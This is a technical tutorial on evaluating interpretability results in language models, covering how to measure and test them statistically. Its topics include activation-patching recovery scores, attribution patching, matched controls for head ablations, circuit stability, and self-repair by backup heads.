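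The ratio is also unstable when the corruption hardly changes the output. Suppose the logit difference is 0.6 in the clean run, 0.5 in the corrupted run and 0.8 in the patched run. The patch added only 0.3 logits, but its recovery is 0.3 / 0.1, or 300%. If nine other prompts each have a recovery of 50%, including this one raises the average to 75%. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) drops pairs with small denominators, which left 229 of 256 pairs on one task. The result then describes only prompts on which the corruption changed the output enough. Averaging the logit differences before dividing keeps all the prompts.

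Recovery can exceed 100% even when the denominator isn't small. If the patched run in the first example had reached 3.4, recovery would have been 110%. This can happen when a patch restores the heads that help the right answer but not the ones that oppose it. The same imbalance can produce a misleading score of 100%. If helpful heads add 6 logits and opposing heads subtract 3, the full model has a logit difference of 3. A circuit with half the helpful heads and none of the opposing ones would also have a difference of 3, and so would score 100%. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

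### Total, direct and indirect effects

A change to the input can affect the output through the component under study or through other paths. Causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, separates these two effects. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) introduces it with the example of a drug that affects a patient's health but also causes headaches. The patient takes aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin, which is the mediator, has its own effect on health. In a neural network, the input corresponds to the drug and an attention head or neuron to the aspirin.

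Suppose a model has three nodes: an input X, a head Z = 2X and an output Y = X + 3Z. The input changes from 0 to 1.

| Effect | What changes | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | The input, with the head free to respond | (1 + 6) − 0 | 7 |
| Natural direct | The input, with the head held at its old value | (1 + 0) − 0 | 1 |
| Natural indirect | Only the head, set to the value it would take under the new input | (0 + 6) − 0 | 6 |

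Activation patching of a single component measures the natural indirect effect. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because the output is a plain sum. If the output were X + 3Z + XZ, the direct and indirect effects would still be 1 and 6, but the total would be 9. The extra 2 comes from the XZ term, which contributes only when the input and the head change together.

Vig and colleagues applied this to gender bias in GPT-2. They measured the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she" after prompts such as "The nurse said that". Changing "nurse" to "man" raised this ratio from 0.14 to 13.1. They define an effect as the proportional change, so the total effect is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or 92.6. The unrounded ratios give 93.8, a difference that comes from rounding the small denominator. On the logit scale, the same change is about 4.5.

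The ratio scale may also account for most of the apparent synergy that led Vig and colleagues to conclude that neurons amplify each other. In GPT-2 small, patching all neurons together had an effect of 112.3, but the effects of patching them one at a time added up to 4.0. Independent contributions to the logit difference multiply the probability ratio. An effect of 112.3 corresponds to ln(113.3), or 4.7 logits, and many small independent contributions totaling 4.7 logits would have separate ratio effects that also add up to about 4.7. For the four other sizes of GPT-2, the separate effects add up to between 2.1 and 6.8, while the same reasoning predicts 4.6 to 5.4. These comparisons are rough because the published figures are averages over prompts.

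"Direct effect" also has a second meaning, which is easy to confuse with this one. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses the term for the part of a component's influence that goes straight to the output, and "indirect effect" for the part that passes through later layers. For Vig and colleagues, everything the S-Inhibition Heads do to the output would be an indirect effect of the input. In the second usage, the heads' own effect is also mostly indirect, because they work by changing what the Name Mover Heads attend to.

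The extra 2 in the modified example is a practical problem for circuit explanations, which often assume that an effect measured for one head stays the same when another head changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, point out that patching one head at a time generally can't test this. Their test uses two heads, A and B, where A feeds B, and measures the effect of replacing B's output twice:

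change in B's effect = [Y(A changed, B replaced) − Y(A changed, B clean)] − [Y(A clean, B replaced) − Y(A clean, B clean)]

In runs where head A is changed, the experimenter must also intervene on head B, because B would otherwise respond to the change in A. Kadu and colleagues found that changing an S-Inhibition Head in GPT-2 small altered a Name Mover Head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. A replication on 24 new prompts met their size criteria for all eight sentence templates. This supports treating the two heads' effects as separate, at least when the Name Mover Head's output is fixed. They call the result exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was unresolved.

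### Scoring a whole circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. In their notation, M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F of a set of components is the average logit difference when everything outside that set is ablated.

For faithfulness, |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. The 26-head circuit's score of 87% comes from a gap of 0.46. Many later studies use the recovery formula instead. Hanna and colleagues write it as

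faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where the corrupted score is the full model's on corrupted prompts. The two percentages differ unless the corrupted score is zero. If the full model scores 3, the circuit 2 and the corrupted model −1, the circuit keeps 67% of the full model's score but closes 75% of the gap. A negative score means that the circuit does worse than the corrupted model. Scores below zero do occur: *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports −0.85 for a GPT-2 circuit on a three-person version of the name task.

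A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. If a model has two identical routes to the answer and either one is enough, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. Completeness asks whether the circuit and the model still match after the same damage. For every subset K of the circuit, the following should be small:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

When a circuit is missing a second route, removing the known route disables the circuit but not the model, so the gap between them is large. The name-task circuit has 26 heads and therefore about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and found only small gaps. They then searched for the worst case by building subsets one head at a time, and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. So the circuit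 is incomplete, although the worst subsets mixed several kinds of head and were hard to interpret.

Minimality asks whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. For each component v, there should be some set K of other components for which removing v makes a clear difference:

minimality = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

Removing K first matters because a duplicate can hide v's contribution. Every component in the circuit reached at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a low threshold.

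Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right answer's logit. Its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. The simpler circuit would look better if judged by faithfulness alone, but removing random sets or classes of heads showed that it was much less complete.

All these scores describe a circuit of one size, and a larger circuit usually looks more faithful. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, instead score a method over circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. They calculate normalized faithfulness f at each size k and take two areas:

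CPR = area under f(k), for k from 0 to 1

CMD = area between f(k) and 1, for k from 0 to 1

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a method finds components that help the model answer correctly, and higher scores are better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the method's circuits are from matching the full model, so zero is best. A circuit with 130% faithfulness raises CPR but counts as an error of 0.3 in CMD. Earlier studies often mixed the two goals, for example by searching for every influential component and then preferring the circuit with the highest performance.

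The areas give little weight to small circuits, even though those are the easiest to understand, because sizes below 1% of the edges make up only a hundredth of the range. Suppose one method's circuits are useless up to 0.5% of the edges and perfect from 1%, while another's are useless up to 5% and perfect from 10%. Their CMD scores are 0.007 and 0.074. A circuit ten times smaller is a large practical advantage, but the scores differ by less than 0.07 on a scale where random circuits get about 0.75, so it is worth plotting faithfulness at each size as well.

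### Interchange intervention accuracy

Faithfulness can show that a set of components is enough for a task without showing what any of them computes. Interchange intervention accuracy tests a proposed algorithm one variable at a time. Mueller and colleagues use the carry in addition as an example.

1. Choose a base prompt, "17+25=", and a second prompt, "30+47=". The first needs a carried 1 and the second doesn't.
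2. In the algorithm, run the base prompt but set the carry to 0, its value for the second prompt. The answer changes from 42 to 32.
3. In the network, run the base prompt but replace the features that supposedly hold the carry with their values from the second prompt.
4. Count a match if the network also answers 32.

The accuracy is the share of prompt pairs on which the algorithm and the network agree after matching changes to both. It depends heavily on the choice of pairs. If the units digits are random, 45% of sums need a carry from the units column, so two random sums have the same carry status 50.5% of the time. Swapping the carry between those sums doesn't change the algorithm's answer, so a patch that does nothing would score 50.5% in a model that adds correctly. An evaluator should use pairs on which the carry differs, or at least report those pairs separately.

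### An effect compared with its spread

Cohen's d, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, divides a difference between two averages by a standard deviation:

d = (mean without the intervention − mean with it) / standard deviation

The usual denominator is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups. Interpretability experiments normally run the same prompts with and without the intervention, so they can also use a paired version, which divides the average change by the standard deviation of the changes.

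Suppose ablating head A lowers the logit difference by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts, while ablating head B lowers it by 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 4. In the paired version, d is 2 for head A and 0.5 for head B. Head A has a small but consistent effect. Head B's average effect is ten times as large, but on many prompts the head may do nothing or even help the wrong answer. Neither measure can replace the other, because the raw change measures how much the output moves and d measures that movement relative to its variation across prompts.

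The choice of denominator can change d a lot. If the model's logit difference has a standard deviation of 1.5 across prompts, both with and without head A, dividing by the pooled standard deviation gives head A a d of only 0.13. Prompts that share one sentence template may also vary less and so produce a larger d for the same raw change. The common labels of 0.2 for small, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for large come from behavioural research, and there is no reason to expect them to fit attention heads.

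Zhang and Nanda's two-standard-deviation rule looks similar but uses the spread between heads. It selects heads that are unusual for the model, which could include a head whose effect is inconsistent across prompts.

### Estimating effects from gradients

Measuring every effect by patching needs a separate run for each component. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all of them from two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass calculates the gradient, which is how fast the output measure M changes as each activation changes slightly:

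estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient of M at the clean activation

Attribution patching estimates a component's effect by treating the rest of the network as linear. Edge attribution patching (EAP) does the same for connections, multiplying the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input.

The estimate fails when the line is a bad fit. Suppose the output equals a component's activation up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. If the clean activation is 3 and the corrupted one is 0, patching lowers the output from 1 to 0. But the gradient at 3 is 0, so the estimated effect is also 0.

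Hanna and colleagues' method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several blends of the corrupted and clean prompts (IG stands for integrated gradients). It blends the prompts' token vectors, since there are no words halfway between "John" and "Mary". If the activation in the example rises evenly from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, five blends give activations of 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the lowest and 0 at the rest, so the average is 0.2 and the estimated effect is −3 × 0.2, or −0.6. More blends would bring the estimate closer to −1.

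Averaging also makes KL divergence usable as the measure. At the clean input, the divergence from the clean output is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero and plain EAP scores every edge zero. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that KL divergence also matches how researchers often judge the finished circuit.

EAP-IG only approximates the effects of real patching. Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, its scores correlated with those effects at above 0.8, always higher than EAP's, but its total error wasn't consistently lower. Its advantage over EAP was in ranking the few most important edges. On the name task, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when scored by logit difference, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 0.8.

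Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons attribution patching misses important components. The first is a flat region like the one above, especially in attention, where a head that already puts nearly all its weight on one token barely responds to small changes. They fix this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after. The second is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. If a component adds 1 logit straight to the output and removes 0.8 through later layers, its true effect is 0.2, but an estimate that overstates the second part by a quarter gives zero. To address this, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates, which takes an extra backward pass per layer.

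According to Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, most of the error comes from how the rest of the network bends in response to a patch, and the shape of the patched component itself says little about it. They add the next term in the approximation, where δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of M:

corrected effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

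If the output is a² and the activation goes from 1 to 3, the true effect is 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives a first estimate of 4. The correction adds the missing 4. The size of the correction divided by the size of the first estimate is a warning score. Here it is 1, so the error may be as large as the estimate. Correcting each neuron's estimate by its own local curvature instead produced errors above 750%, which was worse than making no correction.

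The correction takes about three times as much compute as one backward pass, and Zhang and Wang apply it only to components with a high warning score. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version with five smaller steps cut the error by up to 82%. The smaller steps help in flat regions, where the second derivative is also zero, so a single correction adds nothing.

Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching only to decide which components to patch first. Patching those components identifies the false positives, but it misses any component that attribution patching ranked too low to test. They therefore also patch random groups of the remaining components, which gives a statistical upper bound on how large a missed effect could be.

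## Checking large effects against chance and small effects against backup components

Ablating each attention head in GPT-2 small gives 144 effect sizes, and some of them will look large even if no head matters to the task. If every true effect is zero and random error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest of the 144 measurements will average about 0.26. A component can also matter to the task but show only a small effect when ablated. On the name task, ablating the three Name Mover Heads barely changed the logit difference, although those heads normally write the answer. An evaluator should therefore compare a large effect with the effects of arbitrary interventions, and check whether other components compensated for the ablation when an effect is small.

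### A head ablation with its controls

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) rebuilt a head-ablation study on GPT-2 small one check at a time. The task was to copy a word. Each prompt lists four common words and then repeats the first three, as in "cat road lamp tree. cat road lamp", so the next word should be "tree".

The study started from a bug in an existing program that Huang was auditing. The program was supposed to zero one head at a time. An attention block places the heads' outputs side by side and multiplies them by a matrix, the output projection, before adding the result to the residual stream. The program zeroed a head-sized slice of the output of this multiplication, where each number already mixed contributions from all the heads.

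Suppose two heads output 3 and 1, and the projection returns their sum and their difference, (4, 2). Ablating the first head correctly means setting the 3 to 0 before the projection, which gives (1, −1). Zeroing the first number after the projection gives (0, 2) and removes only part of each head's contribution.

Across the 144 heads, the effects computed by the faulty and corrected programs had a correlation of 0.057, and the two programs' lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. The faulty program still produced a ranking, so its output alone wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

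Huang measured log-probability because accuracy turned out to be a poor measure. GPT-2 small got 0% on simple additions, the comparison task, so an ablation couldn't lower its accuracy there. It copied the right word on 99.5% of prompts, but that word's probability was typically only about 44%, so accuracy didn't show how unsure the model was.

The next problem was that if a researcher picks the heads with the largest measured effects and reports those same measurements, chance can inflate the results. Huang picked the top five heads on 100 copying prompts, then measured their effects again on another 100. Huang compared these effects with two sets of controls: 1,000 random draws of five heads from the whole model, and 1,000 draws with the same number of heads from each layer as the selected set. Layer matching was important because four of the five selected heads are in the first two layers,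 and their effects might just reflect how much damage early ablations do.

| Heads | Average effect on new prompts (nats) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% confidence interval) |
| Random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 (middle 90% of draws) |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 (middle 90% of draws) |

A nat is the unit of natural log-probability, and losing 0.412 nats cuts a probability by about a third. No control draw reached 0.412. With k draws at least as large as the result out of B in total, the p-value is

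p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

which gives 1/1,001, or about 0.001. This is the lowest value that 1,000 draws can produce. It would be too high for testing all 144 heads separately with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests and here gives 0.00035.

The comparison is easier to pass than one might think from the p-value. The ranking of heads was almost the same on both halves of the data (a rank correlation of 0.974), and whenever some heads reliably matter more than others, the top five will have larger effects than five random ones. The result therefore shows that these heads have reproducibly large effects on copying, but they could also have large effects on everything else the model does.

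Huang tested this by subtracting each head's effect on addition from its effect on copying. The difference averaged 0.139 nats for the selected heads and 0.011 for random ones (p = 0.078). Huang then repeated the experiment with 500 prompts per task, having committed in advance to reporting the result. The selected heads still affected copying more than both controls did, but the difference between tasks fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the difference was 0.492 nats, clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.001). The evidence that the selected heads are specific to copying is therefore good for DistilGPT2 and weak for GPT-2 small.

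All these effects come from zero ablation, so a repeat with mean ablation would be the obvious next check.

### What a control has to match

A control can rule out an explanation only if it holds the relevant factor fixed. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) includes a correction that shows this. The paper studies directions that represent concepts such as formality or credibility. A concept's direction turns from layer to layer, and the method selects the layers just after it stops turning. Henry had reported that ablating the direction at those layers weakened the concept much more than ablating it at another layer of similar depth. Henry measured this by how well the final layer still separated sentences that express the concept from sentences that don't.

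Under the original control, the selected layers won 94.5% of comparisons, by an average of 41.9 percentage points. But the treatment ablated 2.57 layers on average, while the control ablated only one. Henry had also matched the control layer's depth only to the shallowest treated layer, so it sat 36% of the way through the network on average, compared with 64% for the treated layers. When the control ablated one layer of similar depth for every treated layer, the win rate fell to 53.3%. Across the 29 models, the difference from chance was not statistically significant (p = 0.456), and Henry withdrew the claim.

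| Control | What it rules out | Selected layers or direction won |
|---|---|---|
| A random direction at the same layer | Deleting any direction would do | 100% of 472 comparisons |
| A random block of layers of the same width | Any block of layers would do | 76.5% of 221 |
| One layer, near the shallowest treated layer | Very little, since number and depth both differ | 94.5% of 382 |
| One layer near each treated layer | Number and depth of layers explain the effect | 53.3% of 493 |

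The random-direction control is easy to beat because, in a space of 768 dimensions, a random direction carries about 1/768 of the separation between the two kinds of sentence. Beating it shows that the concept's direction matters, but doesn't show whether the choice of layer does.

The corrected comparison is also flawed. In 453 of the 493 cases, the network had no later layer available for at least one control, so Henry used a layer where the direction was still settling. In the 40 cases without this problem, the selected layers won only 40% of the time, though 17 of those cases come from one model with incomplete data. Neither the full corrected comparison nor this subset supports the original claim.

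An evaluator can choose a matched control by listing everything that could produce the effect if the claim were false, and holding those things fixed. For attention heads, the control usually has the same number of heads in the same layers. For a direction, the control also matches how much the activations vary along it. For anything found by training, the control needs the same capacity and the same training.

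### Testing a circuit against random circuits

Like a head's effect size, a circuit's faithfulness score needs a baseline, because 87% may be impressive or ordinary depending on what other circuits of that size would score. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns the usual requirements for a circuit into statistical tests and applies them to six benchmark circuits. Two come from transformers compiled from programs, so the true circuit is known. Two more, the name-task and later-year circuits, come from GPT-2 small. The last two come from smaller transformers; one continues repeated sequences (induction), and the other predicts the next variable name in Python documentation.

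Three of the tests are strict:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each score higher on about half of the prompts. The circuit fails if the data show that its share is below 40% or above 60%.
- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score on it. If the two are related, the remaining model still has information about the task.
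- **Minimality.** Every edge should matter. To find out what an irrelevant edge looks like, the team added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and recorded the change, up to 10,000 times. An edge of the circuit is unnecessary if removing it doesn't stand out from these changes.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
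| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Name task | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test can reject a faithful circuit and accept an unfaithful one. A circuit that scores 0.01 logits below the model on every prompt is almost perfectly faithful, but it fails because it never scores higher than the model. A circuit that scores 3 logits too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the rest passes. Passing the equivalence or independence test also means only that the test didn't detect a failure, and a test with fewer prompts is more likely to miss one. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often these tests miss a real failure.

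A less strict test compares the circuit with 100 random ones and requires evidence that it is more faithful than 90% of all such circuits, which in practice means beating at least 96 of the 100. The name-task and later-year circuits passed even when the random circuits were 90% as large as the full model. But even a random circuit that large is easy to beat, because it will probably lack some edges the behaviour needs. If a behaviour needs 100 particular edges and a random circuit keeps each edge with a probability of 90%, it keeps all 100 about 0.003% of the time. The test does show that the published circuits are far better than arbitrary pieces of the model.

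Removing the circuits always did more damage than removing equally large random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. But in GPT-2 small, replacing only the circuit's activations with corrupted ones did more damage than replacing all of the model's activations, possibly because a fully corrupted model still gives a coherent answer to the corrupted prompt, while a mixture of clean and corrupted signals is incoherent. The pattern disappeared under zero ablation, so it depends on the replacement values.

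The published circuits also include unnecessary edges. The team could remove about half the edges in the later-year circuit and about 20% of those in the name-task circuit without making either much less faithful.

### Would the same method find the circuit again?

The tests above start from a circuit that has already been found, but a different sample of prompts might have produced a different one. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured how much circuits change when researchers repeat the search. The study used the gradient-based methods that estimate each edge's effect, on three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

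They first used patching to calculate the edges' effects in GPT-2 small exactly. An edge's effect varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of about half its mean. Estimates from edge attribution patching varied more, with standard deviations often larger than the mean. Such variation isn't alarming by itself, because averaging over many prompts gives a precise mean. If the standard deviation is half the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean.

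The instability comes from turning scores into a circuit. If two edges score 1.00 and 0.98 and the circuit has room for only one, a small change in the data can change which one is included. Méloux and colleagues measured this instability with the bootstrap. They drew a new dataset of the same size from the original prompts, allowing repeats, reran the whole search, and did this 100 times. The average overlap between pairs of the resulting circuits, measured by the Jaccard index, was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their edges.

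Changing the method could matter even more. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two settings of the same algorithm produced later-year circuits with 28 and 10 edges, sharing only 3. Yet the circuits matched the full model about equally well, disagreeing with its output on 19% and 20% of prompts. Either the model has more than one way of reaching the answer, or both circuits are incomplete.

These figures may overstate the problem for good circuits. The circuits from the bootstrap disagreed with the full model on 44% of prompts on average, so many of them were poor explanations anyway. The overlap also counts every edge equally, so it could hide a stable core among unstable minor edges. The team tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable if the average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples exceeds 0.8, which corresponds to two circuits of equal size sharing about 89% of their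 edges. The team gives no derivation for this threshold, but reporting the overlap is useful whatever the threshold.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Evaluators often watch a score while the experiment runs and stop once it looks convincing. This invalidates an ordinary confidence interval or p-value. If there is no real effect, a researcher who tests at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points, and stops at the first significant result, will still find one about 14% of the time.

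*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses confidence sequences, which let researchers check their results as often as they like and stop at any time. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after every prompt, with at least a 95% chance that all of these intervals contain the true value.

For scores between 0 and 1, a standard interval for n prompts, with an error probability of δ, extends this far on either side of the average:

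half-width = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

The simplest confidence sequence replaces δ with 6δ/(π²n²), which spreads the permitted error over all possible stopping points. With δ = 0.05, this correction increases the half-width after 2,000 prompts from 0.030 to 0.070, but it lets researchers check the results during the experiment without invalidating the interval.

A second way to construct the interval is to imagine a gambler for each possible value m of the true average. Each gambler starts with $1 and bets on whether scores will fall above or below m. If m is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The interval therefore excludes any m whose gambler has reached $20. When the scores vary little, the gamblers for wrong values of m reach $20 quickly, and the interval becomes narrow.

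On the name task, Asiaee found that restoring circuits of 3 to 13 heads recovered an average of between 0.959 and 0.972 of the clean behaviour. The betting method gave intervals with half-widths of about 0.005 after 2,000 prompts. With this method, 102 prompts were enough to confirm that the 13-head circuit's recovery was at least 0.90, compared with 1,875 for the simpler method.

A measure can have a narrow interval and still be a poor one. Restoring three Name Mover Heads alone gave a recovery of 0.964, but restoring late heads also restores the effects of earlier ones. Asiaee also limits each prompt's recovery to between 0 and 1, so a patch with 300% recovery counts as perfect. A researcher who tests many circuits and reports the best still needs to correct for this, for example by dividing δ by the number of circuits.

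Intervals also help with small effects. An estimate of 0.05 nats with an interval from −0.15 to 0.25 isn't significant, but the true effect could still be substantial. To argue that an ablation has no important effect, an evaluator needs an interval that excludes every effect large enough to matter. Even such an interval wouldn't show that the component does nothing, because another component may have compensated for the ablation.

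### How a model hides the loss of a component

Imagine a model in which head A always adds 3 to the logit difference, and head B adds 3 minus whatever A added.

| Heads ablated | A adds | B adds | Logit difference | Effect of the ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 | – |
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Ablating the heads one at a time suggests that neither matters, while ablating both removes the whole behaviour. Researchers call this compensation self-repair.

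McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied how later layers compensate for a disrupted one in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family, using prompts about facts. They named the effect after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. For each layer, they measured its output's direct contribution to the top answer's logit, and the drop in that logit when they replaced the output with values from other prompts. Without compensation, the drop should usually be at least as large as the direct contribution, because the replacement also gives later layers bad input, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller.

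When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than before, and several later MLP layers that normally push the top answer's logit down pushed it down less. These MLP layers aren't backups in the sense that head B is, but they hide the damage in the same way. The model showed this self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and so would be an obvious reason for backups to develop.

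Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair across a range of models, which complicates comparing effect sizes between them. The repair was imperfect and noisy, and they traced part of it to neurons that normally erase what a head has written and stop when the head is removed, much like the MLP layers above. Another part came from LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits.

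Rescaling can make an ablation's effect look smaller even when no other component responds. Suppose the final vector has 4 units in the direction of the answer and 3 in an unrelated, perpendicular direction, and the model divides the vector by its length, 5. The answer's score is 4/5, or 0.80. Ablating a head that wrote 2 of the 4 units leaves the vector (2, 3), with a length of 3.61. The score would fall to 0.40 at the old scale, but the model now divides by 3.61, so it falls only to 0.55. The measured drop is 0.25 instead of 0.40, which understates the head's contribution by more than a third.

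Comparing a component's direct contribution with its ablation effect is an easy way to detect self-repair. In the two-head example, head A contributes 3 but has an ablation effect of 0, which is a clear sign of self-repair. The comparison can't identify head B, though, because B contributes nothing until A is ablated.

### Finding the backups

To find heads like B, a researcher can ablate the known component first and then see which other heads have become more important. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, score each candidate u against a set S of known components:

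growth(u) = size of u's ablation effect with S removed − size of u's ablation effect with S in place

For head B with S = {A}, this is 3 − 0 = 3. It is 0 both for a head that does nothing in either case and for a head that is equally important in both. No score based on single ablations in the intact model could distinguish head B from the head that does nothing in either case. The method needs two ablations per candidate, while testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small would take 10,296 ablations.

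On the name task, removing the three Name Mover Heads lowered the average logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the Name Mover Heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

Gong and colleagues then tested whether the growth score could pick out the eight backups among the 141 remaining heads. They measured the chance that a backup ranks above another head, for which random guessing would give 0.5.

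| Ranking method | Score |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based method in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Size of the effect after removing the Name Mover Heads | 0.758 |
| Growth in the effect | 0.941 |

Removing any three important heads might disturb the model enough to bring out the same backups. To check this, the team searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the Name Mover Heads in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. When these sets were removed instead, the growth score was no better than chance at identifying the backups, at 0.40. This control is unusually careful because it matches the strength of the intervention as well as the number of heads.

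To test whether the backups do the repair, the team removed the Name Mover Heads while holding the backups at their normal outputs. The logit difference dropped by a further 0.57. This is about half of the 1.11-logit rise in the backups' contribution, so other components probably compensated for the frozen backups. Freezing the eight heads with the highest growth scores lowered the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, so some heads outside the documented eight seem to help as well.

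The method is less convincing outside this circuit. Across twelve tests on four kinds of mechanism, the growth scores agreed with direct measurements of repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the heads the method selected made an induction circuit more complete than adding random heads did. In only five of them did the selected heads work better than the more obvious choice, the model's next-strongest induction heads. A researcher also has to know the main components before looking for their backups.

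### Directions can have backups too

Redundancy can also occur within a single activation. Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations, then delete the direction the probe uses and see whether the model gets worse. If it doesn't, they may conclude that the model doesn't use the property.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a two-number counterexample. Suppose a layer stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y). The original probe fails, but a newly trained one reads y from the second copy without loss. If the model uses the second copy, the deletion has no effect, even though the model depends on y. If the model uses the first copy, performance collapses, even though y is still available.

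Jiang tested this in 60 small networks of five types, including transformers, that track a running state, such as whether a string has contained an odd number of 1s so far. After Jiang deleted one direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the networks, so the deletion had removed almost no information. On a bracket-counting task, it still reduced the transformer's performance by about a third.

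A stricter test deletes a direction, trains a new probe, deletes that probe's direction, and repeats until no probe beats guessing or the procedure reaches a set limit. Jiang compared the effect with that of deleting the same number of random directions. On two of the three tasks, removing one direction had reduced performance by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network type, while removing random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. On bracket counting, the full set took up 100 of the layer's 128 dimensions, and random deletions of that size were also destructive. With only 32 directions deleted, the transformer lost 83% of its performance, compared with 4% for random directions.

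These results overturn the claim that the properties don't matter, but some of them fail Jiang's check. After the deletion, one type of recurrent network lost 96.5% of its performance on the odd-or-even task, although a new probe could still read the answer with 86% accuracy. The deletion evidently removed the form of the information that the network uses but left much of the information behind. Also, the random directions match the deleted ones in number, but the activations may vary by a different amount along them.

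One network passed the check and gave a real negative result. After Jiang deleted 23 directions, a new probe reached 51.4% accuracy, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the network still solved the task. So the network doesn't need a linearly readable version of the answer at that layer, though it could still be using a nonlinear one.

### Removing whole groups of heads

When a researcher doesn't know the main components in advance, the model's weights can suggest groups to remove together. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) calculated how strongly each head's output in GPT-2 small lines up with what later heads read, and used an algorithm to divide the heads into communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's known induction heads.

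The test used sequences of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The model can predict the copy only by looking back at the original, so the improvement from the first half to the second measures its ability to copy from context. Replacing heads' outputs with averages destroyed the following shares of that improvement:

| Heads ablated | Share of copying ability lost |
|---|---|
| The whole community of 30 | 94.7% |
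| Its five induction heads alone | 60.8% |
| 30 random heads with the same number in each layer | 1.9% (median of five sets) |

Removing 30 heads, a fifth of the model's total, could have damaged almost any behavior. The random sets are essential because they show that the size of the group doesn't explain the loss. In larger models, however, a community can contain more than half the heads in a layer, which leaves too few others to form a matched set that doesn't overlap with it.

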